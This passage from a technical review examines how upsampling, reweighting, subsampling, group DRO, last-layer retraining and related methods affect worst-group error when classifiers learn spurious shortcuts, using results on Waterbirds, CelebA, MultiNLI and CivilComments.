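The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. As width increased, worst-group training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. In the large networks, blond men had the highest test error, even though the networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly.

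The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds with a different kind of model. The researchers passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, computed up to 10,000 random features from the output and fitted a logistic regression to them. With reweighting, the best worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 random features. Among models large enough to reach zero training error, the best was 42.4%. Unweighted training gave about 44% at all sizes, so reweighting barely helped the models that reached zero training error.

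Subsampling reversed the effect of network size. On subsampled CelebA data, larger networks had lower worst-group and average error. One had 15.1% worst-group error and 11.1% average error using 3.4% of the training data. The narrowest network, trained on all the data with upweighting, had about the same average error (11.3%), but its worst-group error was 10.5 points higher.

These results are good evidence against upweighting in large models trained to zero error with little or no regularisation, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because changing a network's width changes more than its capacity to memorise. The simulations test the mechanism more directly. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the information from the spurious feature, leaving only noise, large models had the lowest worst-group error, so size alone does not cause high worst-group error.

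The theory also assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature, which fits some datasets better than others. A network trained on handwritten digits without the colour link classifies nearly all of them correctly, so their shape is rarely ambiguous. In this case, shape is better described as harder to learn than colour. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a network could favour the shortcut because the core feature requires a more complex classifier, but they leave that case to future work.

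### The most extreme examples in each group

It is surprising that subsampling works, because discarding data normally makes a classifier worse. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) study the same maximum-margin classifier and trace the benefit to the tails of the data distribution, where rare, extreme values lie. The classifier's decision boundary depends only on the examples closest to the other class, and a large group has more extreme examples than a small one.

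The size of this effect depends on the distribution. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, so a group of 10,000 examples extends about 1.3 standard deviations further from its centre than a group of 100. With a uniform distribution, which has no tails, both groups extend almost equally far. The largest of 100 draws between 0 and 1 averages 0.990, and the largest of 10,000 averages 0.9999.

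In the analysis, every group has the same shape but a different centre. Within one class, the centres of the aligned and conflicting groups are 2‖ψ‖ apart, where ψ is the shift due to the bias attribute. If the aligned group extends further than the conflicting group by at least this distance, plus small terms for random variation, the conflicting examples never lie close enough to the other class to affect the margin. Training then converges to the same classifier as it would without them, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error with high probability. If the difference in how far the groups extend becomes negligible compared with 2‖ψ‖, as with uniform data, ordinary training already converges to the classifier that uses only the core feature, so subsampling is unnecessary.

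Repeating an example leaves a group's reach unchanged, which is another reason upsampling has no effect in the limit. New examples extend it, but slowly. With a normal distribution, going from 100 to 1,000 conflicting examples raises the average maximum from 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations and cuts the gap to a group of 10,000 from about 1.3 to 0.6. Subsampling the large group to match the original 100 removes the gap. Applying this result to collecting new examples is an inference, as it was with Sagawa and colleagues' bounds.

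At these group sizes, the condition holds only if the two centres are less than about 1.3 standard deviations apart. A strong shortcut such as digit colour separates the groups by much more than that. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem assumes a spurious feature with almost no noise, so the two analyses seem to explain different cases.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested subsampling on features from a ResNet-50. They retrained only the network's last layer on data with equal-sized groups, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. With the features reduced to four dimensions, closer to the setting of the theory, worst-group accuracy rose from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The groups' features did not look uniform when plotted, which is consistent with the theory. But the experiment did not vary the tails, so the gains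 could have another cause. The researchers say only that the phenomenon their theory describes might contribute to the success of subsampling.

### When repetition still has an effect

The limit argument is compatible with the results on coloured digits, where upsampling raised accuracy, because real training stops after a finite number of steps. In practice, the importance of repetition therefore depends on how quickly its effect fades.

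Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, measured how the effect of class weights changes during training. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. Models trained with different class weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. Changing the class weights therefore affected the final predictions no more than chance variation between runs did.

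The effect of the weights faded slowly, however. It began to fade long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, and the effect of more extreme weights took longer to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore make a considerable difference in an ordinary training run. The slow fading may also explain why Asaad and colleagues still gained accuracy from a higher effective sampling rate after their network had fitted nearly all of its conflicting images.

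Later work supports both parts of this account. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found, on cats and dogs, that importance weights had a strong effect early in training, which vanished after many epochs. According to theory covered in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training runs for a finite number of steps, the weights still affect the margin and help balance the training distribution against the target distribution.

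These experiments weighted whole classes, and their data contained no deliberate shortcut. They show that the effect of weighting fades, but not what the network relies on afterwards. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples from one class, unlike weighting, had a lasting effect on the predictions. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results for subsampling.

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, which stops the coefficients from growing without limit. In the derivation above, c then stays finite, so ln(v_i)/c does not vanish. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalise large coefficients, did not restore it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect in a residual network,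 but they could not establish why.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same for groups. On CelebA, they raised the L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, enough to keep training error above zero. Worst-group error in large upweighted networks fell substantially, although a small one still did best. Stronger regularisation did not help unweighted training, and subsampled models did well at most settings. Stronger regularisation also raised the average error of large upweighted models in tests on Waterbirds and synthetic data.

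Regularisation therefore makes upweighting useful again, but it adds a second setting to tune. The same weight of 111 can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object that practitioners have no guide to how much regularisation will produce the intended weighting. Choosing when to stop training is difficult for the same reason, and it matters for upsampling too, because worst-group accuracy collapsed in some long fine-tuning runs.

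**Other loss functions.** Wang and colleagues argue that the loss function causes the problem, not the size of the model. The logistic loss and the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for training classifiers, shrink exponentially as the margin grows. They replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that an example with a large margin m has a loss of about 1/m^α. The weighted loss on example i becomes v_i/(c·m_i)^α. The factor 1/c^α is the same for every example, so it cancels when examples are compared, and the weights keep their effect however large c becomes.

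They proved this for linear classifiers and also found that the usual weights can be too small. If the common class is τ times as large as the rare one and α = 1, their guarantee of low error requires a weight of about τ³ rather than the usual τ. With 100 common examples for each rare one, the weight is about a million. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

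They then trained a ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA, which included only 33 blond men, and continued past 100% training accuracy without regularisation. The table gives results from ten runs on a test set with groups of equal size, so the average accuracy is also the unbiased accuracy.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Standard error of worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
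| Cross-entropy, unweighted | 79.6% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| Cross-entropy, weighted | 79.3% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| Polynomial tail, weighted | 82.4% | 53.3% | 1.5 |
| Cross-entropy, equal groups by subsampling | 82.3% | 72.1% | 8.6 |

Changing the loss made the weights useful, as the theory predicts, but worst-group accuracy was still almost 19 points lower than with subsampling. Subsampling left only 132 training images, which probably explains its large standard error. The first two rows have identical worst-group accuracies and standard errors, which may be a copying error, although weighting did not improve average accuracy either.

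Early stopping improved average accuracy more than the new polynomial loss did. With ordinary weights and cross-entropy, stopping training at the best weighted validation accuracy raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 84.9%. The polynomial loss reached 84.0% under the same procedure. A developer who can stop training at the right time may gain little from changing the loss, but finding that time requires validation data from the rare groups.

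Upsampling and upweighting differ only in their individual batches. With upweighting, about one in ten random batches of 256 from the 1% version of Colored MNIST contains no conflicting image. Upsampling conflicting images to half of each batch prevents this. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) explain the better performance of resampling through dynamical stability, which concerns whether training stays near a solution once it gets there. They support this explanation with experiments in regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

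Upsampling may get closer to a good solution before training stops, but it adds no new examples. With separable data and the logistic loss, it would reach the same limit as upweighting if training continued indefinitely.

### Memorised images inside a trained network

Most of the evidence so far for memorisation is inferred from test error. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for it inside trained networks. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ordinary training. They ranked its channels, the units that each detect one pattern in an image, by the size of their weights and, separately, by the size of the loss gradient for a given group. They then set the one, two or three highest-ranked channels to zero and measured how much each group's training accuracy changed.

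The largest change in a conflicting group was 11.96 points, compared with 2.15 points in an aligned group. Similarly, on CelebA, zeroing up to three channels changed training accuracy by 9 to 10 points for blond men and by at most 5.3 points for any other group.

A change in training accuracy alone does not demonstrate memorisation, since the channels might detect something generally useful for those groups. You et al. therefore compared training images with test images. The table shows the changes in accuracy on Waterbirds, in percentage points, when they chose channels by weight size.

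| Channels set to zero | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

The results for waterbirds on land are consistent with memorisation, because three channels mattered for the training images but hardly at all for new ones. However, this group has only 56 training images, so 10.72 percentage points corresponds to six photographs. For landbirds on water, the difference between training and test images shrank with two channels and reversed with three.

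The network had also not memorised most of the examples that the theory predicts it would. Before any channels were removed, it correctly classified only 47.8% of the training landbirds on water and 69.6% of the training waterbirds on land, against more than 97% in both aligned groups. Sagawa and colleagues' argument is about networks that classify every training example correctly. The low starting accuracy may also exaggerate the contrast between groups, because any disturbance changes more predictions in a group with many images near the decision boundary. The gaps between training and test accuracy, about 12 and 13 points in the conflicting groups and less than 1.5 points in the aligned ones, are clearer evidence of some memorisation.

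You et al. next tried to counteract the memorisation. After 40 epochs of ordinary training, they fine-tuned the network together with a copy that had the top 0.01% of channels switched off, training the two to produce similar internal features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA. With a vision transformer, a different type of image network, it rose by 23.8 and 9.5 points respectively.

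These gains are large, but the fine-tuning also changed several other things, including the loss function. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached only 71.3% when the supervised part of the loss used cross-entropy instead of squared error, so more than half of the 16.9-point gain depended on using squared error. None of the reported variations switched off randomly chosen channels, which would have tested whether the selected channels mattered more than others. The 80.9% is also lower than the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained from ordinary training with well-chosen settings. The experiments did not vary how often the conflicting images appeared in training, so they cannot show whether upsampling makes a network store more of them in this way.

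## Upsampling compared with other ways of balancing the data

A developer who has no new bias-conflicting examples can upsample the existing ones, discard common examples (subsampling) or adjust the weights of whole groups during training. The theory in the previous section suggests that the effect of upsampling fades in long training, while that of subsampling lasts. On the standard benchmarks, upsampling does almost as well as subsampling if the developer tunes it carefully and stops training early.

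### A tuned comparison on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues make the strongest case for resampling. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, and a pretrained BERT on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, weight decay (an L2 penalty) and batch size, and ran each combination five times.

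They balanced either the classes or the groups, in each case by changing the sampling probabilities or by discarding examples. They also tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. Group DRO solves

minimise over f: max over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(f),

where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to one. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective equals the loss of the worst group. In practice, the algorithm adjusts the weights during training so that groups with a high current loss count for more. Group-balanced upsampling instead gives every group the same weight throughout.

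The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent. It leaves out Just Train Twice, a method for unlabelled groups, which the next section covers.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class-balanced upsampling | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
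| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group-balanced upsampling | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group-balanced upsampling beat ordinary training by 4.9 points on average. Most of that gain came from CivilComments, where it was 10.7 points, compared with only about two on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Group-balanced upsampling and group subsampling differed by 0.4 points, which is too small to matter given standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.3 points on individual datasets.

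Group DRO leads only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it and group-balanced upsampling both average 81.3%, and group subsampling averages 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because its shortcut is weak. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling to six equal groups leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, and the best upsampling run stopped after two epochs. Their explanation is a conjecture, which they illustrate with one sentence pair they describe as cherry-picked.

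On Waterbirds, group subsampling achieved the highest accuracy with only 224 photographs, 56 from each group. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the remaining data. Pretraining probably also contributes, because a network that already has useful features for birds needs few examples to combine them. Every method in the comparison had the same 56 waterbirds on land, so the study ranked ways of using a fixed pool and did not test the effect of enlarging it.

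### Validation labels and early stopping

All the figures above depend on group labels in the validation set, even for methods that do not use them in training. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much average worst-group accuracy fell when they chose models by average validation accuracy, without these labels. They also measured the drop when they kept the labels but considered only models with the weakest weight decay and no early stopping. The averages below are the best results minus the reported drops.

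| Method | Full tuning | No group labels in validation | Weak regularisation, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Class-balanced upsampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 |
| Group-balanced upsampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training it. Ordinary training with labels only in the validation set reached 73.5%, while group-balanced upsampling with labels only in the training set reached 61.2%. So a developer with a few hundred labelled examples might gain more by using them to tune an ordinary model than by labelling the training set and upsampling.

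Without early stopping and strong regularisation, group-balanced upsampling lost 12 points and ended only 2.3 points above ordinary training. Group subsampling lost 1.5 points and ended almost 11 points above upsampling. This matches the minimum-norm argument. Group DRO, which also works through weights, lost 10.3 points.

On Waterbirds, upsampling relied heavily on stopping early. The best group-balanced upsampling run used the smallest learning rate and the strongest weight decay in the search, and lasted three epochs. The best group subsampling run used a hundredth of that weight decay and lasted about 175 epochs.

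The network trains on each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times in three epochs of upsampling, and 175 times in 175 passes over the subsampled set. Repeating the rare images is therefore not harmful in itself. Subsampling repeats the common images as often as the rare ones and keeps no more of them, so a shortcut that fits only the common images has no advantage.

### Why upsampling works early in training

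Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a version of Sagawa and colleagues' linear example. The core feature is the label plus a little noise, and a classifier that used it alone would be wrong about once in 10¹¹ examples. The spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so the two agree in 90% of examples when the classes are balanced. There are also 1,200 noise features.

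The spurious feature is multiplied by 4 and the core feature by 1, so the spurious feature is faster to learn. When all coefficients are zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each coefficient in proportion to the average of the label times its feature, which is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. If every group has equal weight, the spurious average is zero and the core average is still 1, so training starts by using the core feature.

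In the experiment, ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorise the conflicting examples. Subsampling the large groups produced one that used the core feature. Upsampling did too at its best iteration, but its worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. The example resembles coloured digits more closely than the setting of Sagawa and colleagues' theorem does, because its core feature is almost free of noise and is only slower to learn.

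Idrissi and colleagues also argue that upsampling with early stopping resembles subsampling. After a short run, the network has seen nearly all the rare examples but only some of the common ones. With N common examples, k random draws include on average

N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

different ones. They report that the best group-balanced run on CelebA stopped after three epochs, having seen only 44% of the common examples. By their own formula, however, 44% corresponds to one epoch, and three epochs give about 83%. Their list of best settings gives 6.2 epochs for this run, which would mean about 97%. By then, the sampler would have drawn each blond man about 180 times.

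The resemblance is closer on Waterbirds, where three epochs cover about 64% of the landbirds on land, but group subsampling keeps only 1.6% of them. Limited exposure to common examples can therefore explain only a small part of why early stopping helps. The fading influence of the weights is a better explanation.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

Class balancing needs only class labels, which a classifier's training data always has, while group labels are often unavailable. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues studied class balancing with standard settings instead of searching extensively for better ones. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They trained without early stopping until the training loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

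With class-balanced upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. These datasets have the largest class imbalances of those tested, with 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one and 7.8 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men.

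Class balancing also leaves the shortcut in place. On CelebA, it raises the share of blond people in each batch to one half, but 94% of them are still women. A rule that labelled every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right for 71% of draws. The network can therefore use gender for most images and memorise the 1,387 blond men, each of whom the sampler draws 5.7 times as often as any non-blond person. Early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, as it did for Idrissi and colleagues.

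Class subsampling avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because a rare group there, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Reducing the landbirds to the number of waterbirds discards about 70% of them at random, including most of those on water.

| Rare group | Number before class subsampling | Number after | Share of the dataset before | Share after |
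|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Class subsampling cuts the number of conflicting images in Waterbirds from 240 to about 112. They make up 5% of the data both before and after, so the background remains as useful a shortcut as it was. On CelebA, class subsampling keeps every blond man because it discards only non-blond people, who are almost evenly split between women and men.

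Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling because it scored below ordinary training on average. They suggest that it can leave out the rarest examples. This explanation fits Waterbirds but not CivilComments, where the method did worst even though the smallest of the four groups would keep about 11,600 comments. LaBonte and colleagues say class subsampling can help unless the larger class contains a small group, which a developer without group labels may not be able to tell.

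### Mixture balancing

Discarding wastes data and upsampling repeats it, so LaBonte and colleagues combined the two. Their method, mixture balancing, works as follows:

1. Choose a ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, between 1:1 and the dataset's own ratio.
2. Discard random examples from the larger class until the data have this ratio, and keep the resulting subset fixed.
3. Train on the subset, upsampling the smaller class so that it makes up half of each batch on average.
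4. Repeat with other ratios and choose the best one on validation data.

A 1:1 ratio gives ordinary class subsampling, and the dataset's own ratio gives ordinary class-balanced upsampling. On CivilComments, the best ratio of non-toxic to toxic comments was 3:1, which keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and 91,545 of the 238,523 non-toxic ones. The sampler then draws each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one, instead of 7.8 times as often.

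Worst-group accuracy with this ratio was 77.6%, higher than with subsampling, upsampling or upweighting. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture reached 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling. On CelebA, subsampling alone was still best at 74.1%, although mixture balancing avoided much of the collapse. The method needed to discard some data. When LaBonte and colleagues kept all of it and only sampled the classes at an uneven ratio, the results were worse.

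Choosing the ratio did not require group labels, because selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. LaBonte and colleagues chose only the balancing method and ratio. Idrissi and colleagues found large losses without validation labels, but they also chose the learning rate, regularisation and stopping point.

That wider search raised the absolute results. With group labels for tuning, class-balanced upsampling reached 82.9% on CelebA using an older network, nearly nine points above the best result of LaBonte and colleagues.

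Collecting about 49,000 more toxic comments would give CivilComments the same 3:1 ratio without discarding any data. Mixture balancing avoids collecting new data by discarding common examples so that rare ones are repeated less, but it adds no variety to the rare group.

### Larger pretrained networks

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks trained with upweighting had higher worst-group error, but LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error when the classes were suitably balanced. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. Increasing the size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among networks that fitted every training example and by up to 40 points among those that did not.

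With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger networks did no better or did worse, especially on CivilComments. With good balancing, accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising after the networks were large enough to fit all the training data, but on CivilComments it fell slightly after that point. In a repeat of the test on CelebA with ResNets, class balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger networks gained nothing extra.

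These experiments kept the number of conflicting examples fixed, so they cannot show that a larger network needs fewer. They also differ from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments in several ways besides pretraining, including the type of network and the use of class weights instead of group weights.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, address the question more directly. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of unusual backgrounds, then tested each resulting network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

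| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% with the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All with the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any conflicting images classified the birds well once the backgrounds were removed. It had useful features for recognizing birds but gave too much weight to the background. Since the network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it may have had many of these features from the start.

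The same table shows that worst-group accuracy with ordinary training rose by 18 points when the share of images with usual backgrounds fell from 95% to 50%. This change gave about ten times as many conflicting images without enlarging the dataset. The network trained only on grey backgrounds reached just 75.2% on ordinary images, so removing the shortcut from the training data helped far less than showing the birds against varied backgrounds.

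Pretraining is not always necessary for a network to learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half and the object that defined the class in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of images, a linear classifier could recover the object from the network's features almost as well as if there had been no digit. When the digit always matched and the object was a hard one (a car or a truck), the features lacked much of the information about the object. Some conflicting examples therefore seem to be necessary when the core feature is difficult and the network has not already learned it elsewhere.

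### Retraining only the last layer

If the features are good and only their weights are wrong, correcting the weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting (DFR). They train the whole network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer, which turns features into a prediction, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set with groups of equal size. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the coefficients. An L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, removes irrelevant features.

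The table shows their results for worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The improvements look smaller next to a well-tuned baseline. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% on CelebA with ordinary training, and measured against that, the gain would be less than 9 points instead of 41. Retraining also lowered average accuracy, by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by about four or five on the other datasets.

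DFR is also partly a way of collecting data. Its balanced set came from the validation data, so on Waterbirds the new last layer learned from 133 waterbirds on land that the rest of the network had never seen. Group-balanced upsampling had only the 56 in the training set. DFR beat it by 5.3 points, and some of that gap may come from having more examples and from the network not having seen them before.

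Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer on held-out images works much better than reusing the training images. Memorisation would explain this, because if the network has already fitted its rare training images through their peculiarities, those images are a misleading test of how well its features work. They also consider it essential to subsample the balanced set instead of upsampling its rare groups. They cite Idrissi and colleagues' comparison as evidence, but the two approaches differed there by only 0.4 points after tuning.

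Later work emphasizes the balance of the held-out data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out set is imbalanced. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that the training images' features collapse towards their class averages while those of held-out images do not. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but did much better when the held-out set was more balanced. They also found that the last layer approaches the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, which is further evidence that practical training rarely reaches the limit described by the theory.

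Retraining the last layer does not remove a shortcut from the features, which limits what it can correct. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues' own test on ImageNet shows a similar limit. They measured how often a network followed shape when shape and texture disagreed. Retraining the last layer on images that had lost their usual texture raised this rate from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

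A recent alternative requires no balanced set. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that a last layer favours features that vary widely. If λ_k is the variance in direction k and v_k is how strongly the classifier uses that direction after rescaling it to a variance of one, the quantity that the maximum-margin classifier minimises is

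Σ_k v_k² / λ_k.

A classifier needs only a small weight to use a high-variance direction, much like the spurious feature in Idrissi and colleagues' toy example. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance and removing the correlations between them.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 90% of them aligned, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. It still clearly beat ordinary training when noise features outnumbered examples. The method depends on the shortcut having high variance, which is plausible for backgrounds and colours but not guaranteed. Holstege and colleagues also report that whitening can improve DFR, so it may complement a balanced set instead of replacing it.

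### Results with newer vision models

There is still little evidence from larger and more recent networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still used a ResNet-50 and BERT to compare its new method with resampling and group DRO. A network's pretraining appears to matter as well as its size. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three image networks with the same architecture and found that DINO, which learns from images without labels, relied least on regions outside the object. It did not vary the number of conflicting examples.

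*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) varied the training examples for two models that take both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sets in which between 0% and 100% of the samples contained a spurious correlation that can mislead such models, and the rest were ordinary samples. They tested the models on types of correlation that had not appeared in fine-tuning.

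As the share of misleading samples rose, both models improved on the unfamiliar types but got worse on ordinary samples. Large pretrained models can therefore still benefit from more misleading samples. However, the number, share and variety of these samples all increased together, and the test did not include upsampling a smaller set to the same share. The worse results on ordinary samples also suggest that the models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

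### Reweighting when groups differ in reality

Balancing can also harm a small group while appearing to help. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common fairness method that gives each training example the weight

P(group) · P(label) / P(group and label).

These weights make group and label independent in the training data without changing the overall size of either. The researchers simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several conditions. In one condition, 20% of people belonged to a minority group, and the outcome the model was meant to detect was more common in that group (13.5%) than in the majority (10%).

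After reweighting, a logistic regression missed 36.8% of the minority's true cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The difference in miss rates between the two groups shrank, but about three quarters of the reduction came from the rise in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Group size matters because reweighting moves a group's predicted log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from the value for its own rate towards the value for the overall rate. With a 20% minority, the overall rate is 10.7%, close to the majority's 10%, so the minority's log-odds fall by about 0.26. When the group with the higher rate was instead the majority, its log-odds fell by only 0.07.

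This study used simulated tabular data and concerns demographic parity, the requirement that a model make positive predictions equally often in every group, rather than image shortcuts. In its simulations, group membership helped predict the outcome at test time, so breaking the link between them was an error. In Waterbirds, breaking the link between background and species is the purpose of the method, because the background does not help predict the species once the test groups are balanced. The simulations still show why a developer should check every group's error rate after rebalancing, since worst-group accuracy would reveal a loss like this one only if it occurred in the worst group.

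## Upsampling when the bias-conflicting examples are not labelled

Group-balanced upsampling and group DRO need group labels, which are often missing and slow to add by hand, so researchers have tried to infer them. They usually train a model that relies on the shortcut, treat the examples it gets wrong as probably bias-conflicting, and emphasise those examples when training a second model.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which early mistakes reveal the conflicting examples. Their analysis covers very wide networks and two classes. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of aligned examples, the condition is

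β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

When this condition holds, the expected margin is positive for aligned examples and negative for conflicting ones for a period at the start of training. The spurious feature must be just over 1.1 times as strong as the core feature if 95% of examples are aligned, and more than five times as strong if 60% are. Mistakes are therefore most informative when the bias is severe, which is also when conflicting examples are rarest.

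### Learning from Failure

The method that Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, Learning from Failure, trains both models at once on the same batches. The biased model minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability the model gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the model already classifies confidently have more influence. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Aligned examples reach a high p first, so this loss strengthens the model's reliance on the shortcut.

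The second, debiased model minimises ordinary cross-entropy with a weight on each example of

CE_b / (CE_b + CE_d),

where CE_b and CE_d are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased models on that example. Suppose the biased model gives the correct label of a green 0 a probability of 0.01 and the debiased model gives it 0.5. The losses are 4.61 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.87. For a red 0, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09.

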